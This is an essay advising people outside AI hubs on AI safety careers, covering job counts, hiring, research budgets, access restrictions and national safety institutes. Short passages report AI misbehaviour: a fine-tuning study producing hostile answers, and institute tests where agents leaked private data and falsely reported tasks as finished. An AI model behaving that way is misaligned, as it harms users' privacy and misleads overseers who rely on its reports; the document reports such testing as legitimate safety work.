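# Whether AI Safety Careers Make Sense in Countries Without Frontier AI Labs

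## The choice, and where the jobs are

AI safety is work to reduce the risks from advanced AI systems, such as models acting against their makers' intentions or people using models to build weapons. The field is small. AI safety organisations employed about 1,100 people full-time in 2025, according to an estimate that missed many academics and Chinese research groups. Most of these employers are in a few cities. The frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are nearly as concentrated. People who live elsewhere and want to help often ask career advisers what they should do.

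People in countries without frontier AI labs who want to work on AI safety have three main options. The first is to stay and do technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Much of this research needs only a computer, some rented processing power and an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The second is to work on their own government's AI policy, in a ministry, a think tank or, if the country has one, an AI safety institute, which is a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. The third is to move to a hub, a city with many AI safety employers, funders and researchers. The main hubs are the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

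Many arrangements fall between moving abroad and staying home. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, advertises its *Research Scientist* post as either remote or in person. It hires people outside the United States through an "employer of record", a firm that formally employs them on its behalf. Short stays abroad are another option. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, offers summer 2027 fellowships that pay £14,000 in the UK or about $25,000 in Washington, according to 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that runs the field's best-known job board.

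### Labs, hubs and middle powers

Which countries have a frontier lab depends on the definition of "frontier". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the one in SB 53, a 2025 Californian law that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It counts a country as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained such a model. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates of their computing power, as of July 2026, put both below the threshold. One larger training run could move France above it without changing much for a job-seeker in Paris.

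The UK is awkward in a different way, because Google DeepMind does much of its work in London but belongs to an American company. London is a hub partly because of DeepMind and partly because of the government. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of 80,000 Hours listings up to March 2026, counted 386 openings in public institutions, 215 of them at the UK AI Security Institute. London also has smaller employers, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and training programmes such as ARENA and LASR Labs.

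A middle power here is a country or bloc that hosts no frontier lab but has a market, a regional role or regulation that gives it some say over how AI is used. Schwab and colleagues define the term by position rather than wealth because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. That definition makes sense for comparing laws, but it groups together people with very different career options.

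Only two of the eleven members of the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenya and Singapore, are from the Global South, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), and Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world. The same paper puts the average institute's budget at $10 million and its staff at a few dozen, so even existing institutes don't hire many people. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a continental institute for research, testing and training, which would be a good place to work but hasn't been built. A policy graduate in Ottawa can apply to an existing institute, while in most African capitals the equivalent job is to help set one up, probably on grant money, which suits a different kind of person.

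### The job counts

An older count of the 80,000 Hours job board, probably from 2023 or 2024, found 112 open roles in AI safety and policy. San Francisco had 61 of them (54%) and London had 16 (14%). The other 35 were elsewhere or remote. People still repeat these proportions, but the board has grown a lot since.

In the second half of 2026, the employers for which 80,000 Hours shows a number had 279 openings between them:

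- 152 (54%) at employers with only US locations
- 49 (18%) at employers with only UK locations, 28 of them at Google DeepMind
- 17 (6%) at employers in both countries
- 53 (19%) at employers tagged as hiring remotely from anywhere
- 6 (2%) at employers in continental Europe, plus 2 at an employer with no location tag.

The tags describe employers, so a "remote" employer may well have some posts that require an office. The total excludes a few important employers for which the site gives no number, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office, and includes a few biosecurity jobs. It also overstates how many American openings are available to foreigners, because 41 of the 152 are government jobs or US policy fellowships, many of which require citizenship or an existing right to work. The only employer with an Asia tag, Concordia AI, had one opening.

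*Jobs*, a job board, gives the location of each role, which shows what cities the jobs are in. Excluding grants and borderline cases, it listed 53 AI safety and AI policy roles posted between 20 February and 6 March 2026.

| Location | Roles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 20 | 38% |
| London | 7 | 13% |
| Washington, DC | 5 | 9% |
| Other US cities | 4 | 8% |
| Remote, within the US only | 2 | 4% |
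| Remote, from anywhere | 5 | 9% |
| Cambridge, UK | 1 | 2% |
| Germany, Switzerland, Canada, France, Israel and one post across several European cities | 9 | 17% |

The drop from 54% to 38% doesn't show that jobs are spreading out from San Francisco, because the figures come from different boards and a fortnight is a small sample. Seven of the twenty Bay Area roles came from one employer, the Center for AI Safety, and without that hiring round the share would be 28%. The bottom of the table does look reliable. Outside the US and UK, the jobs were in rich countries, and none were in Africa, Latin America, or Asia apart from Israel.

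Many people in this position hope for a remote job. Of the five remote jobs in the table, three were in operations and two were in research, one on trends in AI and one on international strategy. So in those two weeks this board listed no technical safety research job that a person could do from anywhere. "Remote" also often means remote within a country. Of 13 remote AI roles on *Effective altruism jobs* in June 2026, eight were limited to the US, the UK or particular cities there, or came with a stated preference for Europe.

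AI Safety Careers, a broader board with looser criteria, gives a similar overall figure. In May 2026, its *Remote AI Safety Jobs* page listed 97 of the board's 504 roles, again 19%, though the 97 included US-only remote jobs and work such as legal data annotation for xAI. A fair guess is that 10% to 20% of advertised jobs are open to someone who stays in, say, Argentina.

Some employers advertise jobs outside the hubs. In June 2026 Anthropic was advertising for a security engineer in Zürich and an economist in Singapore. According to *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, the Singapore AI Safety Hub was looking for an engineer to work on AI verification from Singapore, London, San Francisco or home.

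All these boards are in English, and their editors know the nonprofit world best. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, from early 2025, says the organisation may be missing good roles in sectors it sees less of. A ministry in Seoul or Brasília that wants an AI adviser has little reason to post the job on a British career site. The counts are therefore a decent guide to where specialist AI safety employers are, but a poor guide to how much government work exists elsewhere.

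### How people get hired

Distance from a hub matters more than the counts suggest, because of how these employers choose people. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their main bottleneck was a shortage of senior people. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the supervision gets worse, so an organisation with money to hire may have nobody to supervise a new person. It then looks for people who can work with little supervision, and it wants strong evidence that they can, because a bad hire would be a serious problem.

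Employers most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know. They give both more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, because professors praise all their students.

A good engineer in Lagos may be better than the person a Berkeley team hires, but nobody the team lead trusts has seen the engineer work. Fellowships exist partly to fix this by letting a known researcher see a newcomer's work for a few months. However, employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision.

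Governance employers described a different gap, in knowledge of how government works from the inside. Someone who has spent three years in a ministry already has that knowledge. But the interviewees seem to have had American institutions in mind, and it isn't clear how much experience in Jakarta would count in Washington.

MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, with fewer interviews on the governance side. It also runs a fellowship and ends its write-up with a request for donations, so its praise of fellowships is somewhat weaker evidence. Its basic picture matches what others heard. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that organizations struggle to find people who can own and lead work independently (BlueDot runs courses, so it has a similar interest). 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* is more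 encouraging about roles outside technical research, where several managers thought one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship could be enough.

*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) covers all 69 roles open on 17 June 2026 at eight AI safety organisations that publish their vacancies in machine-readable form. About four of the roles (6%) were open to early-career applicants, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. However, the sample is only part of the field, and the classification rests mainly on words like "junior" or "director" in the title. Most of the remaining titles don't indicate seniority. Only 11 of the 69 adverts gave a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four.

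The February–March listing in *Jobs* gives each role's minimum experience, and there the drop-off in openings for less experienced people looks less steep. Nine of the 53 roles were open to people at entry level, and another 20 to people with one to four years of experience. Only one of the nine entry-level roles was an ordinary job, at a lobbying group in Washington. Five were fellowships or training programmes in the US or London, and three were research posts at German universities. This suggests that universities are the best place to look for a first job outside the hubs.

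The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical execution work to fall within two to five years as AI does more of it. MATS has not checked whether the forecasts in its previous report, from 2024, were accurate, but somebody planning to spend four years working towards a junior research engineer post should consider that it may no longer exist by then.

### Counterfactual impact

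None of this settles what a given person should do, because someone can take an important job and still make little difference. Counterfactual impact is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them, including what the next-best hire would have done.

Suppose an engineer in Santiago has two job offers. One is from a safety organisation in London, where the engineer would do work worth 100 in some invented unit. Hundreds of people applied, and the runner-up would do work worth 90. The other is from a Chilean ministry that is drafting rules on AI. The engineer would do work worth 30 there, but the next candidate knows nothing about AI and would do work worth 5. The engineer would therefore add 25 by taking the ministry job and only 10 by taking the London job, even though the London work is worth more than three times as much.

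Two things could reverse that. The London runner-up, once turned down, will do something else, and if that work is worth more than 15, London is the better choice. The organisation might also leave the post empty rather than hire anyone else on its list, in which case the engineer adds the full 100 by going. This is much more likely for a senior post than for a junior one, given what employers told MATS about the shortage of people who can work unsupervised.

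## Doing technical safety research from home

A person can do a lot of technical safety research from Santiago or Lagos, but some projects are out of reach, mainly for lack of access. A project may need a company's private systems, a model that anyone can pay to use, or just a downloaded model and time to think.

### What the work needs

Some safety work has to happen inside a lab or with a lab's cooperation. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon identified a cybersecurity risk in Anthropic's newest models, and according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic responded by adding guardrails. Outsiders could find the problem (if Amazon counts as an outsider), but only Anthropic could change the models its customers were using.

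Research on a lab's internal use of AI is also limited by what the lab makes public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. A researcher in Bogotá with only the public version can't check the estimate.

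Much more work needs only a paid account with a model provider. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile answers about a fifth of the time. One co-author worked at Warsaw University of Technology, and the main experiment would have run just as well from there as from Berkeley.

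Even Anthropic's own research fellows mainly use open-weight models and public APIs, the paid interfaces through which a program sends requests to a model, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing. Over 80% of the fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers, but they also had Anthropic researchers as mentors, which access to the same tools does not provide.

Other projects, such as studying what happens inside a model as it answers, need the model's weights, and open-weight models are enough for this work. Neo Research, a project that started inside the Singapore AI Safety Hub, published an independent audit of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. Shiba AI Lab in Tokyo, which has about 35 researchers and almost no budget, has presented work at ICML and ICLR, two of the main machine learning conferences.

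Theory needs even less, and so does much of technical governance research, meaning research on the technical questions that AI rules depend on. The Singapore AI Safety Hub has built a prototype for "inference verification", which means confirming that a data centre is running the model its operator declared. The prototype featured at the 2026 World AI Conference in China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, offered a 2026 technical governance fellowship that people could do remotely.

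### The price of keeping up

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the list prices outside customers pay. The figure covers only agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

The best fellowships give fellows about a third of that. The table assumes 21 working days a month, and its last row is an invented example of a small grant.

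| Who | Budget for AI and computing | Per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Median OpenAI researcher, October 2026 | no fixed budget given | $2,400 |
| MATS technical fellow, winter 2027 | up to $16,000 a month | up to $760 |
| Anthropic fellow | about $15,000 a month | about $710 |
| MATS fellow, summer 2026 | $12,000 for 12 weeks | $200 |
| Independent researcher with a small grant | $5,000 for six months | $40 |

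List prices overstate what the AI costs OpenAI, and much of the use is for building new models, which people doing safety research from home aren't trying to do. Hours of agent activity are also a poor measure of quality, and some of the OpenAI researchers interviewed complained about "AI slop". On the other hand, a fellow's budget has to pay for experiments as well as any agents.

The gap is widening in one way and narrowing in another. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows the labs' use growing rapidly. But *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price of any fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continues, what cost $2,400 in October 2026 will cost about $185 in October 2027, though by then OpenAI will be using something better. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient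 Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card reach frontier performance within a year.

A home researcher with a modest budget is roughly a year behind the frontier labs. That is fine for many questions about how models represent things or why a training method goes wrong, but not for questions about what the newest model can do. Home researchers also have reason to avoid obvious experiments with many variants, because a lab researcher with a dozen AI agents can run all of them in an afternoon.

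### Losing access to a model

Paid access can also disappear. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It selected by organisation rather than nationality, so unaffiliated researchers in San Francisco and Nairobi were equally unable to sign up, though the one in San Francisco was presumably more likely to know somebody at an organisation that had it.

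According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a US government export-control order of 12 June 2026 required the company to deny foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. On 26 June the government allowed some government organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Other users, including those abroad, regained access on 1 July.

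Under the order, users abroad lost access to the models for 19 days, the same as most Americans. That is almost a quarter of a 12-week project. Moving to Berkeley wouldn't have helped a Kenyan citizen, because the order covered foreigners there too.

The next order could be worse for foreign researchers, because if labs learn to check nationality, they can cut off foreigners and leave everyone else connected. Export rules also create a problem for remote staff. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a company may be making an export if its foreign employees or contractors can use a controlled model, even indirectly through an internal tool. An American nonprofit with a contractor in Buenos Aires might have to lock that person out of its own software, and might hesitate to hire another.

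The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so projects that used them could continue. As a precaution, researchers should design experiments that also run on a second company's model and on an open-weight one, which stays on their disk once downloaded, whatever the US government decides. They should also save every output from a paid model as they go, since they may not be able to run the model again.

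### The argument over Japan

Cheap labour is a common argument for funding research outside the hubs, and in Japan somebody has worked out the numbers. Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, spent about 120 hours going through the finances and grant applications of Japanese AI safety groups and independent researchers. The resulting estimate is that researchers in Japan cost 1.8 to 2.3 times less than in the United States:

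- A mid-career researcher in Japan earns about $40,000 a year. Taxes, insurance and other overheads add 50%, for a total of $60,000.
- An entry-level research post in the US pays about $80,000 to $110,000. Overheads add 30%, for a total of roughly $105,000 to $140,000.

This compares mid-career pay in Japan with entry-level pay in America, so the gap between people with equal experience is probably bigger. But $40,000 is an average for researchers, and someone good enough at machine learning to do this work could probably earn more in Tokyo.

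Computing power matters more because it costs about the same in dollars everywhere. If each researcher also gets $15,000 a month for it, as Anthropic's fellows do, the yearly cost per researcher is $240,000 in Japan and $285,000 to $320,000 in the US. Japan's advantage then shrinks, with a US researcher costing only 1.2 to 1.3 times as much. Low salaries are a strong argument for funding theory or governance research in Japan, but a weak one for funding compute-heavy experiments.

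Koskinen also estimates that the Japanese groups are about $2.1 million short for 2027. With that money, they could grow from the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees to 44, about 35 of them researchers. That comes to about $51,000 for each additional person, which is less than the $60,000 in the salary comparison and leaves nothing for computing. Some of the 44 would have to start partway through the year or accept less than the average wage. Koskinen discloses running one of the groups that would benefit, and the spreadsheet behind the estimate is public.

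People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications this year and won only tiny sums for event venues. Getting one grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours, and most successful research grants have covered only 6 to 12 months. Some people can't receive foreign grant money for visa, tax or banking reasons. Koskinen knows about a dozen researchers who came to Japan, worked independently for six months, found no funding and left the field.

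The proposed remedy is a Japanese nonprofit that would apply to foreign funders and pass the money on. Twenty people applying to five funders each would write 100 applications, but the total would fall to 25 if each person applied once to the nonprofit and it applied to the five funders. The government's safety institute has a far larger budget, but Koskinen notes that it runs no grant programmes.

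Of course, funders may have turned these applications down because they weren't good enough. Koskinen accepts that some applicants' plans are too vague.

A research engineer at a Tokyo AI governance company raises a different objection, that money will change nothing until Japan decides what it wants to be good at. Singapore chose AI verification, which means testing deployed models and building tools to confirm what AI systems are doing. A government-backed foundation and the Singapore AI Safety Hub both work on this. In July 2026 Singapore published an updated list of research priorities, and later that month FAR.AI opened its first foreign office there. The engineer doesn't insist that one caused the other. In the engineer's view, Japan offers a talented researcher low living costs but no ambitious problem to work on and no visible career.

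The engineer has an interest too, since the company builds evaluation systems under contract to the Japanese government. A national niche also doesn't guarantee funding for researchers. The dozen people who left Tokyo had run out of funding, and a better strategy document wouldn't have kept them there. Singapore had both a niche and state backing, so its example can't settle the argument. But the engineer's point is good advice for an individual. A researcher in Tokyo who picks a problem that a particular institution has said it needs solved will find it easier to write a grant application and will know who to send the results to.

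### Finding colleagues

A remote job is the most direct way to get colleagues without moving, but few remote jobs are in technical research. Fellowships are a bit more open to remote participants. MATS prefers its winter 2027 fellows to come to Berkeley or London, but takes exceptional candidates remotely, case by case. In the summer 2026 round, MATS let mentors decide whether their fellows could work remotely. It therefore makes sense to look for mentors who already supervise people remotely before applying.

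Shared offices are another option. The Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Lisbon AI Safety Hub give local people somewhere to meet, take courses and start projects. Neither founder was local, but the Lisbon founder found that many people in Portugal were already interested and had nowhere to go. These offices are rare, though. One map shows only seven AI safety communities in Africa, fewer than in the Netherlands, and the group in Jakarta is a WhatsApp chat.

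A branch of an established organisation can offer experienced researchers, which a new shared office usually can't. This is why FAR.AI's Singapore office matters to people elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A junior researcher there may be able to work under someone whose opinion researchers in Berkeley respect, without getting an American visa.

Supporters of more hubs start from people in mid-career. A 40-year-old engineer with a mortgage and two children at school can't move to California as easily as a new graduate, and an office nearby might be enough to get that engineer into the field. Supporters also hope that local offices would help new organisations get started, make remote workers more productive and reduce groupthink. The British and Californian communities already have different priorities, and both benefit from arguing about them. Supporters concede four objections:

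- Setting up a good office is hard, and the people able to do it have other valuable things to do.
- A community struggles to grow without an office, but nobody wants to open an office for a community that doesn't exist yet.
- Offices are expensive.
- Putting people close together may be so useful that anything that keeps them away from San Francisco, Washington or London does harm overall, even if it helps those who can't move.

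Supporters add that AI safety generally has enough money, though volunteers do some of the work in Tokyo. The chicken-and-egg problem looks solvable, since a group can start with a weekly meeting in a borrowed room. One proposal is to send an experienced founder to a city for three to six months to set up an office with a local leader. A critic replied that this work depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that existing support for new groups should grow instead. The most serious objection is the risk of drawing people away from the hubs, on which there is some evidence.

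### What distance does to new ideas

Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, a paper in *Nature*, compared teams whose members were in the same city with teams spread across several. They used 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. To measure whether a paper broke new ground, they looked at how later papers cited it:

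$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_j$ the number that cite both, and $n_k$ the number that cite only the references. Lin and colleagues call a paper disruptive if $D$ is above zero, which means later researchers mostly treated it as a new starting point.

As the distance between team members grew from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of disruptive papers fell from about 28% to 22%, and the share of disruptive patents fell from about 67% to 55%. The pattern held across fields, periods and team sizes. This is probably because distant colleagues shared late-stage technical work, such as analysing data, but were less likely to come up with the idea or design the study together.

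This applies only partly to someone doing AI safety research from home. The study is observational, so teams that choose to work at a distance may differ in other ways. Research can also be useful without being disruptive. A careful replication that stops a lab from relying on a broken safety test could be very valuable and still have a disruption score below zero. More importantly, the study compares distant teams with local ones, and a researcher in Accra may have no local team to join. For that person, the alternative to remote collaboration is working alone, which the study doesn't measure.

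Still, a drop of a fifth is small enough that remote work with a strong team is probably better than local work with a weak one. The division of labour also suggests that a researcher who can afford two weeks abroad would benefit most from going at the start, when the team is deciding what to study. They can then work on the experiments with the team over video calls.

### Signs that it isn't working

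Research from home can fail without anyone noticing, including the researcher. The earliest warning is a lack of outside feedback. If no one in the field has criticised a draft or a result after three months, the researcher could easily be solving a problem that somebody else solved last year. A two-page summary is worth sending to the people whose papers the project builds on. A few will answer, and it is very useful to hear "we tried this and it failed" in month three.

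Having no senior collaborator is harder to fix. A reading group of beginners provides company, but its members tend to share the same blind spots, and none of them can give a reference that employers trust. One way to find a senior collaborator is to reproduce an experienced researcher's result on a different open-weight model, send them the findings and offer to do the next experiment. If several attempts like this don't lead to a collaboration, applying for a fellowship is probably a better use of the next two months than more experiments.

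Finally, researchers should check whether anyone uses their results. Before starting, they should be able to name the intended user, such as a lab's testing team, an auditor or a ministry. Six months after publication, somebody should have run the code, built on the method or at least asked a hard question about it. Citations are a slow and noisy measure, so having none by then means little. But if the intended user has read the work and has no use for it, the researcher should change topics before applying for another grant.

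## Working on national policy or in a national AI safety institute

Researchers in Nairobi and Seoul can study the same open-weight model, but policy advisers in the two cities work with very different governments. Anyone considering a policy job should first estimate how much the country can change the way people build or use AI, at home or abroad.

### Where leverage comes from

A country without a frontier lab can have leverage for several reasons:

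- It funds research. Canada's 2026 AI strategy promises to expand the national safety institute, according to Schwab and colleagues. Public money goes a long way in such a small field.
- It has a place in the chip supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Dutch export rules affect who can train frontier models.
- It votes in regional or international bodies. Ireland votes on EU laws that apply to any company selling AI in Europe.
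- It has good ties to Washington or Beijing. Singapore gets on with both, which makes it a plausible host for talks.
- Other countries copy its market rules. Germany has this leverage through the EU. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's version of Chile's AI bill closely follows the EU's AI Act.

Votes vary a lot in value. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations also has AI guidelines, but adopting and enforcing them is up to each member state (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, 2026).

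Influence also depends on the post. An official who drafts Dutch export controls has a lot of it, while a digital skills adviser in the same government has almost none. Applicants should ask which decisions the post contributes to.

### Why local applicants are hard to replace

Many of these jobs are closed to most of the world's AI safety researchers. Australia's public service hires only citizens unless the head of an agency makes an exception. Canada's gives preference to citizens and permanent residents, and EU institutions normally require citizenship of a member state. If a qualified local turns down one of these jobs, an American researcher usually can't take it instead.

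Language also limits who can do this work. Schwab and colleagues had nobody with a good command of Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean, so they used AI to translate laws in those languages and asked experts to resolve discrepancies. AI translation can help an outsider read a Korean statute, but it helps less with predicting how people will respond to it. A Japanese expert told the team that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", even when it has no legal force.

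A Korean speaker who understands both AI safety and how the ministries work is therefore hard to replace. This advantage is smaller in Canada, which already has a large AI research community and does much of its government work in English.

### The dispute over what to work on

Safety advocates in middle powers have mostly tried to influence how American and Chinese companies build AI. Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) argues that this no longer works and now does harm.

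Leicht argues that foreign regulation works best when few people are paying attention. Mid-level officials can agree on rules, companies get used to complying, and the rules become hard to remove. AI is now too prominent for that. If a European requirement became expensive, a lab could ask the US government to threaten retaliation, and Leicht doubts that the EU would keep the requirement. Leicht is even more sceptical of international "red lines", because the United States won't let other countries decide what it does on AI.

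European advocates of AI safety can damage their reputations both in America and at home. In America, opponents can dismiss AI safety as a European import. At home, advocates ask their governments to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause, and some have been reluctant to support European data centres for fear of adding another competitor to the AI race. Officials then have less reason to trust them on other subjects.

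Leicht would rather they worked on three things:

- Defences against misuse. A government that can't change the models has to fund protection against criminals and terrorists who use them.
- Economic disruption. The US can tax its AI companies and redistribute the money. A country whose workers lose their income to those companies can't.
- National AI strategy. Badly prepared governments might start conflicts, or even try to stop AI development by cutting off chip supplies, which Leicht calls economically suicidal.

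The argument about enforcement is persuasive, but it is a prediction, and Leicht supports the claims about reputation with political observation rather than polling.

One US-based adviser, who often talks with people abroad, holds nearly the opposite view. The adviser suggests that a country could be the first to endorse a treaty banning superintelligence, or that several could sign a preliminary agreement. A country with no frontier development could also ban it while allowing everyday uses of AI, and would give up little by doing so. Lobbyists with tens of millions of dollars oppose regulation in the US, and advocates elsewhere may face less resistance.

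The adviser's main evidence is a wargame played at a conference, with teams representing the US, China and the EU. The US and Chinese teams spent most of the game sabotaging each other and ignoring European rules. Near the end, the EU team proposed a treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, and the other two teams signed it. The adviser admits that wargames aren't reality. This was a single game, and the players may have been more worried about AI than real heads of government are.

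A country also gives up little by adopting an early ban only if nobody there plans to build a frontier model. South Korea is about to spend heavily on trying to build one, so a Korean official who proposed a ban would be opposing national policy.

A more technical reply to Leicht concerns the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Schwab and colleagues report an argument by Iradukunda (2025) that companies that sign the Code will apply its safety measures everywhere, because the measures act on the model itself and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. They also report Christoph's (2026) counterargument that a company can sell the same model worldwide and give only Europeans the full paperwork. But Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing the risks may eventually require changing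 the model. Those are the models at issue, so this part of the dispute depends on how demanding the EU turns out to be.

An organiser who leads AI safety work in Nigeria raises a different objection, that Leicht is writing for places like Canada and the EU, which have working institutions and enough economic weight for others to notice their interests. Nigeria first has to be included when governments negotiate the rules. The organiser still agrees with much of Leicht's argument. Nigerian officials tend to find talk of existential risk abstract and Western, but respond immediately to the fear that AI companies will take the value of Nigerian work and data to San Francisco. In the organiser's experience, training officials about misuse helps them both protect Nigerians and contribute more at international negotiations.

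### What twenty governments have done

Schwab and colleagues' mapping, published in August 2026, is a useful check on both sides' claims. In June and July, the researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for four kinds of rule on general-purpose AI: duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test systems, bans and their monitoring, and duties to report serious incidents. AI helped extract about 80% of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

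Of the 382 provisions found, 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU and Brazil had more than half of those 85, and ten jurisdictions had none.

Two jurisdictions, the EU and South Korea, impose a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The paper's abstract states that only the EU does, but its section on evaluation counts Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as such a duty. The two jurisdictions define the riskiest models differently. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, while South Korea requires $10^{26}$ operations and two further conditions.

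Most of the rules concern how people use AI rather than how companies build it. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments have already made the change Leicht recommends. That fits Leicht's view of what middle powers can do, but it suggests that governments neglect the subject less than the safety movement does.

The treaty proposal has less national law to build on. Of the 127 bans in the sample, 90 concern uses of AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. Only one covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, none covers offensive hacking abilities, and none sets a level of capability at which it takes effect. A supporter could reply that with so few precedents, the first country to act would stand out.

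The mapping can't show whether any rule changed a developer's behaviour, because it records what rules require, not what companies do. If the EU's Code led a lab to test its models more thoroughly for customers everywhere, the counts would be the same as if the lab had only written longer documents. The counts also give a minor section of a law the same weight as a major one, and leave out defence and national security. The twenty jurisdictions aren't a representative sample.

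On this evidence, Leicht's advice seems right for most countries, but the EU is an exception. Its AI Office can demand information from developers, run its own evaluations and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Iradukunda says the office has too few resources for its mandate. An EU citizen with the right technical skills should consider working there even if Leicht is right that enforcement will be politically difficult.

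### Inside a safety institute

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has legal power to act on what it finds. The others can test and advise, and their budgets are small. Canada started its institute in 2024 with C$50 million for five years, an average of C$10 million a year. If 30 people used AI at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher, their usage would cost about $18 million a year at list prices, so institute staff have to choose their experiments carefully.

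South Korea's institute, which opened in November 2024, gives a good idea of the work. It tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, according to the ZDNet Korea article *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). The institute published the models' names and the types of test, but almost none of the results. Its tests cover cybersecurity, national security and what AI agents do on their own, according to *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026).

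In June 2026 the institute published its first detailed report, on tests it had run with Singapore's institute to see whether AI agents leak private data. Agents following ordinary instructions sometimes looked up or disclosed sensitive information, and some reported tasks as finished when they hadn't used the necessary tools. Agents that did the task well did not always handle data safely. The report identified the models only as A, B and C. The institute's director promises to publish as much as possible in future unless the company involved refuses.

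That condition shows how much the work depends on developers' goodwill. By June 2026, the institute or its ministry had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements include plans to share test methods, test models in Korean and attack AI agents to find weaknesses. The agreements help with access, but a company that dislikes a result can keep it private.

The institute may have more influence over Korean companies. The government is running a competition to develop a national AI model, and a representative of the institute has said that it tests every entrant for performance and safety every six months. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government reduced the field to three teams in August and eliminated Motif Technologies despite its strong results on global benchmarks. Officials therefore consider more than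 benchmarks, but most safety scores are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether safety affected the decision.

Two finalists should emerge in February 2027. A separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3 billion) is due to start in March, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. If that programme succeeds, Korea will have its own frontier developer to regulate, and people who already know how to test its models will be valuable.

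Institutes elsewhere offer different jobs:

- Japan's institute tests models with developers' agreement and pays an outside company to build some of its test systems, so part of the work is open to people outside the civil service.
- Singapore concentrates on publishing test methods and tools, which companies may use or ignore.
- Canada divides the work between academic programmes and government-directed research. Its national research council recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models.
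- Australia's institute has no enforcement powers, but New South Wales requires its own agencies to assess AI systems, including whether a system resists shutdown or deceives people. A job in state government could therefore have more practical effect than one at the national institute.

Nationality rules depend partly on which public body runs an institute. Korea's AI safety institute is part of a state research institute rather than a ministry, which probably makes it easier to hire foreigners, though national-security testing may still require clearance. Applicants should check the nationality and clearance rules before starting an application.

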